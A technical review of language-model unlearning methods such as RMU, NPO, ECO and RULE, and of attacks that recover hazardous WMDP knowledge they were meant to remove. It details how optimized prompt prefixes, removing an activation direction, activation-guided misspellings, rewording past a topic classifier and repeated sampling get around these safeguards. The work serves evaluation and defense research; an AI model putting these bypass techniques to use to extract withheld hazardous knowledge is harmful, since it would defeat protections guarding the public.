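Łucki and colleagues examined the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model. They gave it a multiple-choice question from WMDP and compared the activations for different tokens at layer 7. The activations looked ordinary up to the 22nd token. The next token began the word "virulence", and from there on the activations for nearly all tokens pointed in much the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 would mean exactly the same direction). The original model did not show this pattern. RMU therefore works roughly like a switch that a suspicious word turns on for the rest of the text.

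RMU responds more to particular words than to the user's intent. When Łucki and colleagues asked an RMU-treated model how to protect oneself from bacteria, it began with sensible advice about washing hands, then made spelling mistakes, and ended in fragments. They suspect a feedback loop in which mildly suspicious words in the model's own answer disturb its activations further.

### Searching for a prompt with GCG

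Li and colleagues tested their method with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search that tries to make the model produce a target the attacker chooses, usually the opening words of a compliant answer. The loss $J$ is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the target, so lowering $J$ makes those words more likely.

PGD could change pixels by tiny amounts, but tokens can only be swapped whole. GCG therefore represents the token at position $i$ of the added string as a vector $e_i$ with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, set to 1 for the token in use and 0 for the rest. The gradient of $J$ with respect to $e_i$ roughly estimates how each possible replacement would change the loss. At each step, the program shortlists the replacements with the lowest estimated loss, runs the model on a sample of them, and keeps the one that lowers $J$ the most.

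GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist token changes, but the search depends on it. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a string of 20, there are 640,000 ways to change a single token, far more than the program can try. If the gradient carries no information, GCG becomes a slow random search.

### A near-zero gradient presented as robustness

Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, offered an explanation of why GCG had failed against RMU. They assume that unlearning has worked well, so that every token of a hazardous text gives

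$$h_\theta(t) = c\,u + \varepsilon,$$

with a small error $\varepsilon$. Whatever the upper layers learn about the prompt has to reach them through these activations. If $g$ stands for the upper layers, the attacker's loss is therefore close to $J(g(cu))$. Neither $c$ nor $u$ depends on the prompt, so changing a token leaves the loss almost where it was, and the gradient with respect to the prompt is close to zero. An attacker using GCG receives what Dang and colleagues call "unreliable, uninformative gradient signals" and cannot find good replacements. They present this as a gain in robustness.

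The derivation has a gap, because a small error can have a large slope. The function $0.01\sin(1000x)$ never exceeds 0.01, yet its slope reaches 10. If $\varepsilon$ behaved like that, the gradient would be large and erratic instead of near zero. It would still be of little use to GCG, so the practical conclusion may hold. The assumption is also only roughly true of the model that Łucki and colleagues examined. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 differ by 63% of that length, so there could still be large differences between prompts.

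More seriously, the argument covers only text that has already turned the switch on. An attacker wants a prompt that keeps it off, and the assumption is false for such a prompt. The derivation does not establish whether such prompts exist.

Dang and colleagues cite the failed GCG attack by Li and colleagues as evidence. But that experiment was first reported for CUT, whose target contained the original activations and so varied from text to text, so the derivation does not strictly apply to it. If their explanation is right, the experiment is also weaker evidence of unlearning, because a search without a usable gradient would have failed whether or not the model had unlearned anything.

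RMU has obfuscated gradients if its gradients are useless but the knowledge is still there. Dang and colleagues argue that the gradients are useless and count this in RMU's favour, while Łucki and colleagues supplied the evidence that the knowledge is still there. RMU fits the term even if it is reserved for defenses that spoil gradients by design. Although RMU adds no rounding step or loop to the network, its loss function trains the activations to be nearly constant, so the flatness is part of the design.

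### A search designed for RMU

They first found that GCG would be the wrong attack even with a perfect gradient. Given a hazardous question and the beginning of a correct answer, the treated model still continued with nonsense. GCG optimizes a prompt to produce such a beginning, so it could fully succeed at that and still recover nothing. Plain GCG may therefore have had a poor objective as well as a poor gradient.

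Their enhanced GCG differs from the usual version in the string's position and the search's objective. In a language model of this type, a token's activations depend only on that token and those before it. GCG normally puts its string after the question, where it cannot affect how the model processes the question, and by then the switch is already on. Łucki and colleagues put the string before the question so that it could keep the model from recognizing the question as hazardous.

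They also added a loss that compares the treated model with the original one. In simplified form it is

$$\sum_{l\in\{5,6,7\}}\sum_i w_i\,\big\|h^{(l)}_\theta(t_i) - h^{(l)}_0(t_i)\big\|^2,$$

where $h^{(l)}$ stands for the activations at layer $l$, $t_i$ are the tokens that follow the string, and the weights $w_i$ are larger for early tokens. Instead of only asking for certain words at the output, the search now tries to undo the disturbance at the layers where it arises. Early tokens matter most because a disturbance there spreads to all later ones. This loss can also reward partial progress, since a string that delays the disturbance by a few tokens already scores better. Both models receive the same string, so the target moves during the search. A fixed target worked less well, although a moving one lets the activations drift from those that the original model would have without the string.

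Łucki and colleagues tuned the string on six WMDP questions that the original model had answered correctly and the treated model had not. When they put it in front of all the biology questions, accuracy rose from 29.9% to 53.9%. The original model scored 64.4%, so the attack recovered about 70% of the lost accuracy. This gain was roughly 305 questions, so the six used for tuning account for almost none of it. On the cybersecurity questions, where RMU had less accuracy to remove, the attack raised accuracy from 27.7% to 35.3%, recovering about half of the loss from the original model's 42.6%.

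These results show that some prompts bring back much of the knowledge. Łucki and colleagues did not report results for each change separately, so it is unclear how much each one contributed. Moving the string to the front might have helped even if the gradient had already been good. The case for obfuscated gradients therefore rests on the mathematical argument and the success of the changed attack, without a direct measurement that isolates the gradient as the cause.

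A tester can also miss a successful attack by judging it from the wrong output. Li and colleagues checked whether the model wrote an answer or gibberish. Łucki and colleagues took the most probable of the four option letters as the model's answer, which can reveal knowledge even when the model cannot write a sentence. They found strings that restored fluent conversation but led the model to give confident wrong answers, and the strings that produced the highest accuracy did not always produce the most fluent text. Accuracy also depended on the prompt format. With one string, it reached 51.4% when the question was in the model's chat format but only 31.2% when it was not.

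They therefore warned that "noise-based unlearning can produce misleadingly positive results during evaluation with GCG". They say this happens because the usual versions of GCG cannot handle noise in the activations.

### Removing one direction

An attacker with the weights can leave the prompt alone and change the activations while the model runs. Suppose that RMU adds roughly the same vector to the activations for every hazardous text. The attacker can then estimate the vector's direction by running many such texts through the original and the treated model and subtracting the average activations. If $r$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, the attacker removes it by computing

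$$h' = h - (r\cdot h)\,r,$$

which leaves everything at right angles to $r$ as it was.

Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, tried this on the same Zephyr model. They had noticed that hazardous prompts made the activation vectors much longer from layer 8 on, which is consistent with RMU flooding the activations with what they call "junk". They estimated one direction for biology and one for cybersecurity and removed both. The model became coherent again and recovered about 71% of the lost accuracy in biology and 45% in cybersecurity, though some of its answers were fluent but wrong. They concluded that RMU has a shallow effect, which hides knowledge, and a deeper effect, which keeps some knowledge inaccessible even after the junk is removed. They guessed that fine-tuning had turned neurons that once helped with hazardous topics into sources of junk, but preliminary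 experiments were inconclusive.

Łucki and colleagues repeated the attack with a separate direction for every layer. This brought biology accuracy to 64.7%, against 64.4% for the original model, and cybersecurity accuracy to 41.6%, against 42.6%. Accuracy on general knowledge stayed at 57.3%. As far as multiple-choice questions can measure, this slightly better version of the same attack recovered the knowledge that the first had missed, so RMU had not removed it.

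Łucki and colleagues report another result that bears on the near-zero gradient. When they removed the direction only at layer 7, after all three altered layers, accuracy still rose to 56.7%. If the activations had been exactly $cu$ at that point, removing $u$ would have left the upper layers nothing to use. The information about the question must have survived in the remainder, the error $\varepsilon$ that Dang and colleagues treated as negligible.

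### Changing a few characters

Łucki and colleagues also got past RMU by altering the text of the questions. Since RMU changes only early layers and reacts to particular words, they expected unusual spellings might not trigger it. They inserted 13 kinds of extra characters, at spacings from every character to every 15th, and accuracy on WMDP hardly changed.

They then let the model's own activations decide where to make the changes. A program computed how closely the activations for each token matched the unlearning direction at layer 7. It went through the question from left to right, altered the first token above a threshold by splitting it or adding a character, and started again until no token exceeded the threshold. With the best threshold, the treated model came within 2.2 points of the original model. (Both models answered the altered questions here, so the comparison allows for any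 harm that the alterations did to the original model.)

The altered questions also made the original model's answers far more plausible to the treated model. With unaltered questions, the treated model's perplexity on those answers, a measure of how surprising it found them, was about 1,600 times the original model's. The alterations reduced this ratio to about 16. The same altered questions raised the accuracy of another RMU-treated model, a version of Mixtral, by up to 29%.

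This attack needs no gradient with respect to the prompt, yet it did better than GCG, which uses one. Athalye and colleagues had listed this kind of mismatch between attacks among the warning signs for image defenses. A tester who had stopped after the evenly spaced changes failed could have reported, based on thousands of altered questions, that RMU withstands misspellings, and would have missed the ones that defeat it.

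### Three objections

Most of these attacks used the original model, which a real attacker may not have. This limitation matters for a company that keeps its models private, but less for open models like Zephyr, since anyone can download both versions. Łucki and colleagues also estimated the direction without the original model, by comparing the treated model's activations on hazardous questions with its activations on harmless text. Removing that direction gave 52.5% when the harmless text came from Wikipedia and 54.6% when it was general-knowledge questions. Both results are well short of 64.7%, but they recover about two thirds or more of the loss.

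A related worry is that the original model might have passed its knowledge to the treated one during the attack. Feng, Xu and colleagues object in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some recovery tests put substantial new information into the model. This is a strong objection to many tests that involve further training, but it has less force here. A string tuned on six questions can hardly contain the answers to some 300 others, and removing a direction takes information out of the activations rather than adding it.

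Defenders of RMU can also say that Li and colleagues never claimed it would protect against people with access to the weights. They designed it for companies that offer a model through an interface and may let customers fine-tune it. If customers did, the company would apply unlearning after the fine-tuning and before anyone could use the resulting model. One of RMU's developers made this point in a reply to Arditi and Chughtai, and wondered whether the method should count as unlearning or as a robust form of refusal.

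For simple prompts, the narrower claim has held up reasonably well. Łucki and colleagues got little from RMU by paraphrasing questions, translating them or adding examples. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) tested eight methods with simple prompt attacks and reports that RMU resisted them, whereas Hindi filler text raised accuracy under another method, ELM, to 57.3%. But an attacker needs the weights only to find a string or an alteration, which anyone can then type in without them. The result on Mixtral suggests that an attacker might prepare the text on an open model and use it against a closed one.

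In the first paper, Li and colleagues also claimed that the method affects the model's knowledge, beyond protecting it at the interface. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the right answer from the activations at each layer, and the probes did only slightly better than guessing. They took this to suggest that the method "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially". The direction attack contradicts this claim. According to Łucki and colleagues, the right answer becomes readable in the original model only at about layer 19. The probes probably failed because the treated model's upper layers receive disturbed activations and never compute the answer, although the model still could if someone removed the disturbance.

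The most instructive objection is that methods without noise also failed. Łucki and colleagues attacked two other versions of Zephyr, both trained without a random target. One used negative preference optimization (NPO), which lowers the probability of the correct answers to hazardous questions. The other used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to prefer refusals.

| Method | No attack | Enhanced GCG | Direction removed |
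|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 53.9% | 64.7% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 46.0% | 45.1% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 49.0% | 50.7% |

All three models had a biology accuracy of 64.4% before unlearning. Much of the knowledge survived NPO and DPO too, so the random vector cannot be the reason that knowledge survives unlearning. Fine-tuning and pruning brought some of it back in all three models. The attack on directions also works on LUNAR. *Red teaming LLM unlearning* reports that removing the main direction of LUNAR's weight change restored every answer in the forget set.

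The random vector produces a misleading test result. It hides the knowledge from the usual prompt search, yet RMU lost more of its protection to the new attacks than NPO or DPO did. The comparison is not quite fair, since Łucki and colleagues gave RMU some special attention when designing their search, and NPO also did more damage to the model's general knowledge. But their attack that removes directions undid RMU completely, and they did not need to tailor it to RMU.

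### Variants with more randomness

Dang and colleagues proposed Adaptive RMU in 2024 because RMU with a fixed $c$ has little effect in a model's middle and later layers, where activations are already longer than $c$. For each text, Adaptive RMU multiplies $u$ by a constant times the length of the original activations, which makes unlearning work at most layers. At layer 7 it lowered biology accuracy to 23.7%, compared with 28.8% for ordinary RMU, but the general knowledge score fell by 1.8 points. The direction $u$ is still fixed, so EOT helps an attacker no more than it does against ordinary RMU.

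A later paper from much the same group does add fresh noise, but only during training. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) addresses harmless questions that happen to contain a word from the forget set. The researchers replaced one wrong option in general-knowledge questions with a virus name common in the forget set, which should not affect the answer. The original Zephyr model scored 59.8% on these questions, and the RMU-treated version scored 47.3%.

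Their remedy, random noise augmentation (RNA), adds a small random vector $\delta$ with mean zero to the original activations that serve as the target for the retain set. The score on the altered questions rose to 52.3%. How the noise achieves this is less clear than the paper's theory suggests. For RMU's squared loss,

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\,\|h_\theta - h_0 - \delta\|^2 = \|h_\theta - h_0\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|^2,$$

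and the last term does not depend on the weights. On average, then, the noise leaves the gradient used in training unchanged, and any benefit must come from the extra variation between training steps. The theory assumes instead that the finished model behaves as if the noise were still there. Even under that assumption, the probability it gives for the model to reject the effect of a stray word is never more than one half.

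The robustness that Dang and colleagues claim for RNA thus concerns users who mean no harm and whose questions contain the wrong word. They do not claim that it stops anyone from recovering knowledge, and their own account of unlearning methods is that these "hide rather than erase target knowledge". They nevertheless ran recovery attacks on their own treated versions of a model that originally scored 64.5% in biology:

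| Method | No attack | Enhanced GCG | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0% | 30.9% | 64.0% |
| RMU with RNA | 30.5% | 42.8% | 59.4% |
| Adaptive RMU | 29.4% | 43.9% | 64.8% |
| Adaptive RMU with RNA | 31.3% | 34.6% | 58.8% |

RNA made prompt search more successful against RMU and less successful against Adaptive RMU. It gave some protection against attacks that remove directions, but these still recovered more than four fifths of the lost accuracy. Dang and colleagues conclude that RNA has no consistent effect on a model's resistance to recovery. Models with RNA also relearned the material faster when retrained on it.

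In the first row, enhanced GCG raised RMU's accuracy by only 2.9 points, compared with 24 points when Łucki and colleagues ran it. Dang and colleagues tested a different model, and they describe their search as raising the probability of a target text, without mentioning the loss on activations, which may be why the gain was so small. If they had run only that attack, ordinary RMU would have looked like the most secure of the four, but removing a direction from the same model restored nearly all of the lost accuracy.

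## Noise drawn at every query and what repeated sampling reveals

A user who repeats a prompt to an RMU-treated model meets the same obstacle each time. Other defenses draw new noise for every query, and most chat products choose their words partly at random even without a defense. In both cases, a user who fails once may succeed by repeating the prompt.

### The same input, submitted again

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, consider an attacker who resubmits the same image until the classifier mislabels it. They call this the Nag Factor. The attacker needs only the returned labels, not gradients. If a randomized classifier labels the image correctly with probability $p$ on each independent try, it labels the image correctly on all $N$ tries with probability $p^N$. With $p = 0.95$, this probability is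 36% for 20 tries and 0.6% for 100.

A classifier with fixed noise gives the same label every time it sees the same input, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a query. Averaged over all the noise patterns the defender might have picked, it is exactly as accurate on the first try as a classifier that draws fresh noise for each query. From the second try on, the classifier with fresh noise can only do worse than the fixed one.

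How fast a randomized classifier's accuracy falls when it must be right on every try depends on how its errors are spread over the images. Suppose it gets 88% of single tries right. If every image has the same 88% chance on each try, only 8% of images will be classified correctly on all 20 of 20 tries. If the classifier is always right on 88% of the images and always wrong on the rest, that share stays at 88% for any number of tries. The average over single tries is the same in both cases, so a tester cannot use it to tell which one applies.

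Lucas and colleagues measured the effect of repeated tries on randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results to simulate repeated tries. Accuracy with fresh noise fell below accuracy with fixed noise as the number of tries grew, even when each try was a vote over 100 copies, the number the method's designers used.

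### Three defenses with their noise held still

Fresh noise might still help against a single, well-prepared attempt. To test this, Lucas and colleagues made deterministic versions of three image defenses by resetting the random number generator before every prediction, then attacked both versions of each with PGD. For randomized smoothing, the two versions were equally robust once the vote included about five noisy copies of the image. The second defense adds noise to the image and then adjusts it to look more typical according to an energy-based model. Its two versions were nearly equal in robustness throughout.

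The third defense, DiffPure, adds noise to the image, then cleans it with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. With one fixed noise pattern, DiffPure kept 67% accuracy under attack, compared with 88% for the fully random original. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%, and three patterns were enough to match the original.

Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the cleaning step, since a single pattern preserves three quarters of it and three patterns work as well as an unlimited number. But the 21-point gap is large, and one could equally attribute it to the randomness. The randomness might really help, because an image tuned to one known pattern may exploit quirks of that pattern and fail against another. The gap might also be an artefact of the attack, because a gradient computed with one pattern can point PGD in the wrong direction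 when the next query uses a different one.

The version with three patterns could settle this, because an attacker who knows all three can compute a gradient for each and take the exact average, which is EOT without sampling error. If accuracy then dropped well below 88%, the gap would have been mostly a weakness of the attack. If it stayed near 88%, defeating several patterns at once would be a harder task in its own right. Lucas and colleagues do not report this comparison, so the 67% describes a defense with one known pattern and is not an upper limit for the original.

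They also point out that randomized smoothing loses its mathematical guarantee when the noise is fixed. The guarantee assumes fresh noise, because an attacker who knows the fixed patterns can target them. In their experiments, this knowledge made almost no difference to smoothing with five or more copies, but they leave open whether this holds in general.

Fixed noise also lets a tester check PGD by brute force. Lucas and colleagues cut slices of one to six dimensions through the space around each test image and tried the points of a grid one by one. They did this on k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defense that others had already shown to obfuscate gradients. Of the images that at least one search method proved vulnerable, one run of PGD found 92% on an undefended classifier but only 63% on the defended one, while the grid search found 98% and 95%, respectively. If the noise were redrawn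 at every point, a tester using such a search could not easily tell a weak spot from an unlucky draw.

### Noise added to forbidden prompts

*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) brings this kind of noise to language models. Its method, embedding-corrupted prompts (ECO), leaves the model's weights untouched. A small separate classifier estimates whether each prompt concerns the topic to be forgotten. Prompts it doesn't flag pass through unchanged. If it flags a prompt, the program corrupts the prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens at the model's input, and the model answers the corrupted version.

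The only thing the program learns about the corruption is its strength, a single number $\sigma$. It wants the model's scores on the forget set to match $\hat v$, an estimate of what a retrained model would score. If $d(\sigma)$ is the average gap between the two, each step computes

$$\sigma_{k+1} = \sigma_k - \eta\,\frac{d(\sigma_k+\mu) - d(\sigma_k-\mu)}{2\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is a small test change and $\eta$ the step size. This requires running the model at two strengths and comparing the results, with no gradient through the network, so it takes little compute even for very large models. On Zephyr-7B, ECO lowered biology accuracy on WMDP from 64.2% to 24.7%, which is chance level, and left general knowledge at exactly 58.9%. Liu and colleagues then reused the same strength on 100 models with up to 236 billion weights.

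The main version of the method uses Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The description does not specify whether the program draws this noise once or anew for each query, which matters if some trace of the question survives the noise. Suppose that fresh noise led the model to choose the right option 30% of the time and each of three wrong options 23.3% of the time. A single answer would reveal very little, but after 1,000 repetitions there would be a more than 99% chance that the right option was the most frequent. If the noise were fixed for that question, the user would get the same answer all 1,000 times.

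ECO does not seem to need randomness. Liu and colleagues also tried deterministic corruptions, such as setting entries of each embedding to zero or flipping their signs. On the largest TOFU forget set, they used the benchmark's p-value to compare the results with the model that had never seen the 20 authors, where higher is better. Adding noise to the first entries of each embedding gave 0.18 on one model and 0.008 on another, while zeroing the first entries gave 0.81 and 0.99. They had not tuned the noise separately for these tests, so better settings might close the gap. Still, on this evidence, a developer worried about repeated queries could use the zeroing version without losing anything.

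### Filter or unlearning

Łucki and colleagues left ECO out of their experiments because they do not consider it unlearning. ECO keeps the original weights and the knowledge in them, and uses a detector to decide which prompts reach the model without added noise. They see this as equivalent to a safety filter that answers forbidden requests with a standard refusal, and describe choosing a suitable noise as "merely obfuscating the refusal". They acknowledge that ECO had the best results on WMDP.

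The ECO paper predates this objection but contains an answer to it. Liu and colleagues assume that users see only the model's answers and token scores. For that setting they adopt a definition called weak unlearning, which requires outputs like those of a retrained model but places no requirement on the weights. A standard refusal fails this definition, because a model that had never seen the forget set would answer questions about it badly rather than refuse. The noise is meant to produce such bad answers, which a refusal cannot provide.

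That answer supports a claim about access and partly supports a claim about influence, as far as outputs can show influence. The support for the influence claim is limited because ECO matches the retrained model's average scores on a chosen set of metrics, not its answer to every prompt. The answer does not support a claim about knowledge because, as Liu and colleagues say, anyone who has the weights can run the model without the classifier.

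The protection therefore depends on the classifier's accuracy. Outside researchers found that the first WMDP classifiers had learned to react to a line in the question template that names the subject, and largely ignored the question itself. Detection would have stayed near-perfect in a test that used the standard template throughout. Liu and colleagues removed that line from the training data, generated 3,000 new practice questions and trained the classifiers again.

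They also had people rewrite the forget-set questions for TOFU. The original classifier missed 1.5% of the rephrased questions and 7.5% of those wrapped in text typical of attempts to get past a safety filter. Training on machine-written variants reduced the 7.5% to 1.75%. The classifier is deterministic, so repeating a prompt word for word gives the same result, but each new wording is another chance to get past it. If each wording had an independent 7.5% chance of being missed, at least one of 20 would get through 79% of the time. The misses are probably not independent, since some questions must be easier to recognize than others. But whenever the classifier misses, the user gets the full knowledge of the original model.

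None of these papers shows that a determined attacker can defeat ECO. After inspecting the detector's code, Łucki and colleagues outline two ways to mislead it, but they state that they ran no experiments. Liu and colleagues write that their approach does not address motivated adversaries who attack the classifier, and they recommend adversarial training against them. The objection that ECO leaves the knowledge in the weights follows from its design and does not depend on a successful attack. Nobody has yet tested whether ECO keeps that knowledge from users who know how the defense works.

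### What greedy decoding leaves out

Even a model without any added noise usually gives varied answers. At each step, it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary, and the decoder turns the scores into probabilities

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

and draws the next token from them. The temperature $T$ controls how much the draw favours the top-scoring tokens. A second setting, top-p, limits the draw to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Greedy decoding skips the draw and always takes the most probable token, so the output is the same every time.

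Most tests of unlearning use greedy decoding because it is easy to reproduce. But suppose a model began its answer with the right name 90% of the time before unlearning, and afterward begins with the right name 35% of the time and one false name 40% of the time. Greedy decoding always gives the false name, so the test records complete success even though a user who samples gets the right name about once in three tries.

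In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) built the first formal evaluation around this gap. They sample $n$ answers to a question, count how many leak, and compute a Clopper–Pearson bound, an upper limit on the leak probability that holds with a chosen confidence whatever the true distribution is. If no answer leaks, the bound at 95% confidence is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or about 0.3% for 1,024 samples.

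In one test, Scholten and colleagues used a published version of Llama 2 that its developers had made to forget Harry Potter. They counted an answer as a leak if it contained the key word. Greedy decoding indicated that the knowledge was gone, but for 38% of the questions the upper bound on the leak probability was above 10%. This is weaker than finding that the model leaks 10% of the time, because the bound also depends on the number of samples. With fewer than 29, it would exceed 10% even if no answer had leaked. The leaks they found by sampling are better evidence. They also drew 1,024 answers to one TOFU question and showed that methods with identical greedy scores can have very different distributions of leakage.

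Their remedy adds a penalty on entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, for questions in the forget set. This pushes the model to give the same unrevealing answer nearly every time, while a smaller, opposite term preserves variety elsewhere. They also set the temperature to zero whenever the model is very confident. This second measure acts only on the decoder, so someone who runs the model with another decoder would not be affected by it. It therefore supports a claim about access to the knowledge, but not about whether the model still contains it.

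### The most revealing of k answers

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, ask what a user can get by sampling the same question repeatedly. Each answer $j$ receives a score $S_j$ between 0 and 1 for how much it reveals, and

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\le j\le k} S_j\Big],$$

the expected score of the most revealing of $k$ independent answers. If the score is simply 1 for a leak and 0 otherwise, and a single answer leaks with probability $q$, this becomes $1-(1-q)^k$. A model that leaks in 1% of its answers thus leaks at least once in 64 answers with a probability of 47%, and in 128 answers with a probability of 72%. It is the same calculation as for the classifier that has to survive $N$ tries, with $p = 1-q$.

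To estimate leak@$k$, one could draw exactly $k$ answers and take the highest score. That estimate is right on average but varies a lot. Reisizadeh and colleagues draw $n$ answers, where $n$ is at least $k$, and in effect average the highest score over every possible group of $k$ among them. For scores of 0 and 1 with $c$ leaks, the estimator is

$$\widehat{\text{leak@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

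The fraction is the share of groups that contain no leak. For graded scores sorted as $s_{(1)} \le \dots \le s_{(n)}$, their estimator can also be written as $\sum_{j=k}^{n} s_{(j)}\binom{j-1}{k-1}/\binom{n}{k}$, which weights each score by the share of groups in which it is the highest.

With 200 answers of which two leak, the estimate is 54% for $k = 64$ and 87% for $k = 128$. These are higher than the 47% and 72% above, although two in 200 is also 1%. There is no contradiction: a model with a true rate of 1% will produce no leak, one leak or several in different batches of 200, and the estimates average out to the correct values over all such batches. But for a single question they can be far off. If none of the 200 answers leaks, the estimate is zero, while the 95% bound still allows a leak rate of 1.5%, which would mean an 85% chance of a leak in 128 answers. Averaging over hundreds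 of questions removes most of this noise. When Reisizadeh and colleagues repeated an entire TOFU evaluation 25 times, the standard deviation was only 0.7 points at $k = 128$. (They label the model in that test as one treated with their own method, RULE, but its scores match those of a different method, GradDiff.)

They criticize Scholten and colleagues for measuring average leakage per answer and ignoring how it grows over repeated attempts. The criticism is only partly fair, because for any one question, an upper bound $\bar q$ on the leak probability also bounds the chance of at least one leak in $k$ answers, at $1-(1-\bar q)^k$. Their objection to averaging over questions is stronger, because an average can hide opposite changes in different questions. For a TOFU model treated with NPO, 19.0% of greedy answers leaked and 20.5% of sampled ones did. The two rates are close because two changes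 nearly cancelled out: the questions that were safe under greedy decoding, about four fifths of the total, leaked in 10.7% of samples on average, while leakage on the others fell from 100% to 62.4%.

### Results on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

For TOFU, Reisizadeh and colleagues used a Llama model with about a billion weights and the 400 questions about 20 authors. They drew 200 answers per question, and a separate language model judged whether each answer implied the correct one. Word overlap would have misled them here. One answer named the wrong genre for an author and still scored 0.8 out of 1 for overlap, because the rest of the sentence was the same. With $T = 1$ and no top-p limit, the results were as follows:

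| Model | leak@1 | leak@128 | Score on retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 88.6% | 36.9% |
| Retrained without the 20 authors | 16.9% | 62.2% | 38.2% |
| GradDiff | 26.1% | 83.5% | 36.4% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| NPO with entropy penalty | 24.6% | 76.4% | 37.7% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 55.2% | 35.0% |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 60.2% | 37.7% |
| PMC | 1.0% | 14.9% | 23.5% |
| RULE with GradDiff | 0.1% | 4.1% | 39.7% |

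GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO and is unrelated to the BLUR benchmark. PMC trains the model on whichever of its own answers a preference model favours. Scholten and colleagues proposed the entropy penalty, which gave no benefit over plain NPO in this test. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested the penalty without the temperature change that was meant to go with it.

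Leakage depended heavily on the decoder's settings. With top-p at 0.2, leakage on TOFU barely rose with $k$, even at a high temperature. This is expected because when the most probable token has more than a 20% chance, top-p removes all the others and decoding becomes greedy. With top-p at 1, leakage rose with $k$ even at a low temperature. A developer can therefore make a model look safe under sampling by choosing settings that allow very little randomness.

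One of their examples shows that a model can leak an answer after an unlikely start. They drew 500 answers to a MUSE question about the price of a driving test, and only two leaked the price. Averaged over those two, the probability of the correct first digit was about 18% once the answer had begun with the currency sign, and the probability of the correct digit was about 86% near the end of the price. If two in 500 is the true rate, a user who draws 128 answers has a 40% chance of seeing the price.

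Across the whole MUSE news task, NPO's word-overlap score rose from 0.23 with one answer to 0.94 with 128 answers, close to the original model's 0.97. BLUR-NPO's score rose from 0.12 to 0.79.

Reisizadeh and colleagues tested two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, on the biology questions of WMDP. Leakage from the RMU model grew with the number of samples $k$ when the decoder allowed much variety. This happened both when the model chose option letters, where guessing alone would eventually hit the right one, and when it wrote free answers, which another language model graded. The NPO model's accuracy stayed at 26% however many samples were drawn, but NPO had damaged the model so badly that its free answers were gibberish. When offered a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the NPO model chose it more than 90% of the time. Its flat accuracy is poor evidence that the knowledge was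 removed, because a model unable to answer anything would show the same pattern.

### The retrained model produces the answers too

Reisizadeh and colleagues open their paper with a question about which number will replace Polish bus route 666. The answer, 669, is in a news article that belongs to the forget set. Under greedy decoding, the unlearned models and the retrained model all gave irrelevant text. Within 64 samples, they all produced 669, even the retrained model, which had never seen the article in its fine-tuning. Since the question mentions 666, a nearby number is a natural guess, and 64 tries allow many guesses. In other examples, the retrained model also produced the size of a data theft and the number of job cuts.

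The TOFU results show the same thing on a larger scale. The model retrained without the 20 authors gives a correct answer within 128 samples in 62.2% of cases. BLUR-NPO does so in only 55.2%, so its correct answers are not evidence that the forget set still influences it. Much of the retrained model's success probably comes from guessable questions, such as those about an author's genre, and some may come from errors by the judging model.

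At $k = 128$, the original model is 26 points above the retrained baseline, GradDiff 21 points and NPO 12, so GradDiff and NPO have left a good part of the influence in place. LoUK is far below the baseline for a single answer (4.9% against 16.9%) but almost level with it at 128 (60.2% against 62.2%), so one value of $k$ is not enough to compare them. The baseline also shows that leakage is spread unevenly over questions. If the retrained model had a 16.9% chance of answering each question correctly, it would get practically all of them right within 128 samples. It reaches only 62.2% because it often gets some questions right and almost never gets others.

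Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. Their own figures do not support this in every case if the claim is about influence, and the bus route is a poor example of it. A target of zero makes more sense if the claim is about access to dangerous knowledge. Even then, a correct answer that turns up once in 128 samples is of little use unless the person asking can tell it from the other 127, for example by trying each one as a password.

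### Training on the leaks

Reisizadeh and colleagues attribute the leakage to a fixed forget set, which teaches the model to avoid particular sentences but not other ways of giving the same answer. Their method, Robust Unlearning under the Leak@k metric (RULE), keeps extending the set. After an initial round of ordinary unlearning, it samples many answers to each forget question from the current model, adds to the forget set any that leak more than a chosen threshold, and trains the model on the enlarged set. It extends the retain set in a similar way, then repeats the cycle.

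This is the counterpart of adversarial training for image classifiers. On TOFU, RULE worked very well. Leakage within 128 samples fell to 4.1%, and its retain score was the highest in the table. On MUSE the gain was smaller. At $k = 128$, leakage was 0.68 for RULE with NPO and 0.79 for BLUR-NPO. RULE with NPO had a retain score of 0.20, compared with 0.32 for the original model, and it leaked slightly more than BLUR-NPO when only one answer was sampled.

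RULE's success on TOFU has two limits. Leak@$k$ tests RULE with the attack it trains on, repeated sampling of the forget questions, so the result is no evidence about attacks on activations or weights. RULE also overshoots if the aim is to undo the influence of certain documents. The treated model scores 4.1%, which is 58 points below the retrained model and more than twice as far from it as the original model was before unlearning.

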